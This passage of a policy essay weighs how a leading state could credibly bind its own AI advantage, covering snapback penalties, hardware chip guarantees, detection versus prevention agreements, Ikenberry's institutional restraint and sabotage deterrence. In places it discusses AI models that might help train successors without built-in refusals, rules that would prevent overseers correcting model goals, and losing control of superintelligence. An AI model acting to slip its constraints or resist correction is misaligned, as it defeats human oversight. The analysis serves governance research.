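Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the Iran nuclear deal. If a participant complained that another had seriously broken the deal, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return after a fixed period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member friendly to Iran could not use it to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025 and hold that the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China reject this. But the automatic penalty applied only to Iran, the weaker party, so the United States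 faced none when it left the deal in 2018.

False alarms would be a serious danger. A mechanism with a 1% chance of one each year has about an 18% chance of at least one in twenty years, and each would cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. A rival could also forge the signal just before launching its own attack. An override would help with both problems, but a leader could also use it to escape the penalty.

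The leader could also escape more slowly, by building new systems without the mechanism, though that would at least take money and time. Patell and Guest raise the possibility of a trigger that also responds to the construction of unrestricted systems, which would require the mechanism to monitor most of the country's AI research.

### Making the act impossible

Except for the active shields, every measure so far leaves the leader able to attack and is meant to make it regret doing so. The shields are a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option to attack. Developers could try to do the same with AI itself in two ways. They could make sure that their models lack dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons that would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Or they could build models that have those abilities but never use them to overwhelm another country, whoever gives the order.

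The first is difficult because AI's abilities are broad. A model that is good at physics and engineering in general will be of some use for weapons, so its developers would have to suppress skills that emerge without deliberate training. Suppressing enough of them might also spoil the model for medicine and industry. Even a model limited to peaceful uses might help invent a material or sensor that the armed forces could later exploit without further help from AI.

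The second depends on making models refuse reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. The refusal also has to carry over from each generation of models to the next. AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, so a model that refuses to attack anyone might still help train one that doesn't. Patell and Guest consider models that would assist only with successors bound by the same rule. But the people responsible for an AI system usually want to be able to correct its goals, and this scheme would deliberately prevent that. If the rule contained a mistake, every later model would inherit it.

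Rules built into chips might be easier to trust than rules inside a model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor that sits beside each AI chip in a sealed case. It could accurately report what the chip had done, or block certain uses, such as training a model above an agreed size. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would disable itself.

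Since neither bloc would trust a processor made by the other, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two. Each bloc would make one to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would achieve nothing unless the other had it too. A third country could trust the pair as long as it believed the two blocs weren't conspiring. Both sides would still need to trust the part that compares the outputs, so the proposal also includes nested cases, each made by a different bloc.

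A processor can enforce a limit on size much more easily than a ban on aggression. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip would have difficulty detecting even that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs. The technology might also take several years to develop, and the millions of chips already in use don't have it.

### Detecting a violation or preventing it

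Once such devices existed, states could use them in two ways. Under an agreement based on detection, the devices would only report violations, and other states would respond by retaliating or leaving the agreement. Under an agreement based on prevention, the devices would block forbidden work, and no state could change the rules without the others' digital signatures.

Prevention seems to be the stronger constraint, and it has an advantage when the leading state may change its mind, because a new president couldn't cancel the rules by announcement. The United States could start making chips without the devices, but replacing its existing chips would take time, and other countries would have warning.

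The comparison between detection and prevention changes if one side suddenly breaks the rules. Under detection, every state has unrestricted chips, so the others can respond to a violation by starting the same forbidden work at once. This may lead to a frantic and dangerous race, but the violator starts with only a small lead. Under prevention, a state that secretly found a flaw in the devices could unlock all its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked, and its advantage would be larger if the rules were tighter.

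The cheating state might even make this worse. Aarne and Petrie imagine that each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, so that every chip received the latest version. A state that had freed its own chips could refuse to sign the next version and leave its rivals with chips that no longer worked. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent that, but in an agreement among three powers, two could still refuse together to extend them. A country like China, which worried that a single American company might be able to turn off its chips, would find it hard to accept a device that needs foreign signatures every few months.

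A simple model helps to compare the two kinds of agreement. Let 1 be the value of keeping the agreement and W the value of winning the race. Let D be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone, and F the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. Cheating is then unattractive if

W × (1 − D) × F < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as F is below about 74%. Under detection, a quick response might keep F near 60%, which makes cheating worth 0.81. Under prevention, if a secret flaw raised F to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would fail. Aarne and Petrie therefore think detection would probably be more stable. They make an exception for a world where a few hours of cheating could bring decisive victory, which they did not find plausible in April 2025.

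Their two players are evenly matched, though, unlike a dominant supplier and its rival. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning however quickly the rival responds, and the other numbers are unchanged, cheating is worth about 1.3. The leader would then keep the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe at about 30% or more. So either kind of agreement is least reliable for the state that most needs to be bound, unless that state fears the technology itself.

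### Can institutions hold a dominant state?

Dominant states have bound themselves before, or at least appeared to. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies what the winners of great wars did with their new power. A winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions that serve its interests but also limit what it can do. Ikenberry calls the last option strategic restraint, and finds more of it in each successive settlement (1815, 1919 and 1945).

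Weaker states accept the bargain because they fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, and rules and regular consultation make both less likely. The winner gives up some advantages now in return for an order that others accept and that may outlast its supremacy. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which limits "the returns to power", so a party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winners can't use their victory to abolish the party.

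The United States after 1945 is the main example of a strong state binding itself through institutions. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, NATO, and a security treaty with Japan, although it was strong enough to dictate more. Ikenberry argues that democracies are better at binding themselves because the institutions they join are harder for them to leave. He also thinks this kind of binding helps explain why the Soviet Union let a united Germany join NATO, since Western institutions made Germany and its allies less likely to take advantage of Soviet weakness.

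Realists, who think power decides most things in international politics, expected America's allies to turn against it after the Cold War. When they didn't, some realists argued that the United States was too strong to oppose. Ikenberry answers that this can't explain why relations among the industrial democracies stayed so open and cooperative, or why their institutions kept growing. It is hard to tell whether a weak state trusts a strong one or has given up opposing it, because it may behave in much the same way in either case.

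Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubts that the institutions it describes limit a dominant state's power. The published exchange among Jervis, Nau and Schweller includes a more moderate view, that institutions can change what states want and what is in their interest to do. On this view, they do so partly through habit, though habit is not a strong force when vital interests are at stake. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an awkward case, because the United States first sought the Security Council's approval and then went to war without it. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, returned to his argument in light of that war and the rise of China.

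When the state to be reassured is a rival, the more damaging criticism is Glaser's (2019) objection that the idea of a liberal international order deals mainly with relations among its members and much less with states outside it. NATO may have reassured West Germany that the United States would neither dominate nor abandon it, but it was hardly meant to reassure Moscow. The Baruch Plan did try to include the rival in a binding institution, but the Soviet Union saw it as a body in which the United States would command a majority.

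A permanent lead would also weaken the leader's incentive to make the bargain. A winner that expects to decline has good reason to set up rules that will protect it later, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage expects to keep its position and so has little need for that protection. Ikenberry's argument therefore applies best early on, while the leader is still unsure how long its lead will last.

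### Is such trust possible at all?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence not to use it against them. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intentions. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan from *Superintelligence Strategy* under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. The threat is believable for now because the data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and most AI companies have poor security. States would begin with small disruptions and make clear what would provoke larger ones.

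Patell and Guest reply that this dismisses trust without addressing whether a state could earn it deliberately. They concede that their measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, but they think real rivals will be less sure.

Sabotage doesn't remove the need for trust either. A government that slows its AI project because of a threat has to believe that the threats will then stop, and coercers had this problem with Iraq and Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want transparency, inspection and continuing talks. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. A leader that left its data centres exposed would give rivals something to destroy if it broke its promises, and it would have more to lose as its AI industry grew. This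 would restrain the leader only until it could defend the sites, or until progress became too fast for anyone to react. One critic thinks AI that improves itself could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

Another objection is that a state able to bind itself becomes easier to blackmail. If the United States had no way to make a permanent commitment, nobody could demand one. Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger and suggest developing devices that suit only reasonable promises, such as respect for sovereignty. Their suggestion favours narrow devices over general ones. A missile that won't fly over China is of little use for extracting other concessions, but a chip that enforces any rules its signatories choose could enforce a trade concession as well as a limit on weapons.

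The general devices could also lock in a bad rule. Governments would be writing rules for a technology that its own developers don't fully understand, and some governments might use the rules to control their citizens or hold back a competitor. Aarne and Petrie would give each major power a veto over new rules and always exempt small-scale computing. They also consider rules that can only become looser over time. But a state with a veto can also block the correction of a mistake, and rules that can only loosen can't be tightened to meet a new danger.

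### Avoiding the advantage altogether

A rival might reasonably prefer that the leader never become so strong. To prevent that, states could preserve a balance of power in AI by capping the computing power each uses, sharing their leading models, or giving one another a way to veto the largest training projects.

Aarne and Petrie compare a balance of power with a promise to respect sovereignty, under which the leader could race ahead as long as it developed nothing that threatened other countries' deterrents. The leader would much prefer the promise. But nobody can list the dangerous technologies in advance, and by the time an unforeseen one appears, the weaker state may be too far behind to object. The weaker state therefore has good reason to demand a balance of power early, while it still has something to bargain with. This is a lot to ask of the leader, which would have to give up an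 advantage it already holds and agree with its rival on what counts as balanced.

The other way is to refrain from building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments are in a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only for fear that the other will. They think governments mistake this for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Holding back is better for both, they argue, because even the winner might lose control of the technology. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge of it could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain, so an American victory might destroy the system of government it was supposed to protect.

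Aarne and Petrie's inequality shows when this is right. Neither side gains by cheating first when the inequality holds, so the problem is one of trust, but when it fails a state gains by cheating even if its partner is honest. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of success is 95%, a leader that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is tempted to cheat, while one that puts it at 40% is not. A rival deciding whether to believe an American promise to hold back would therefore want to know how dangerous American leaders think superintelligence is.

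A promise not to build superintelligence would still need inspection, and a later government could still break it. But the rival would be nearly as strong when the promise was broken as when it was made, and could respond by resuming its own work. Katzke and Futerman add that a state can hold back from superintelligence without giving up a general lead in technology, so the leader could keep much of what it now values. It would have to forgo whatever only superintelligence could provide, and a government confident that it could control such a system may be unwilling to do so.
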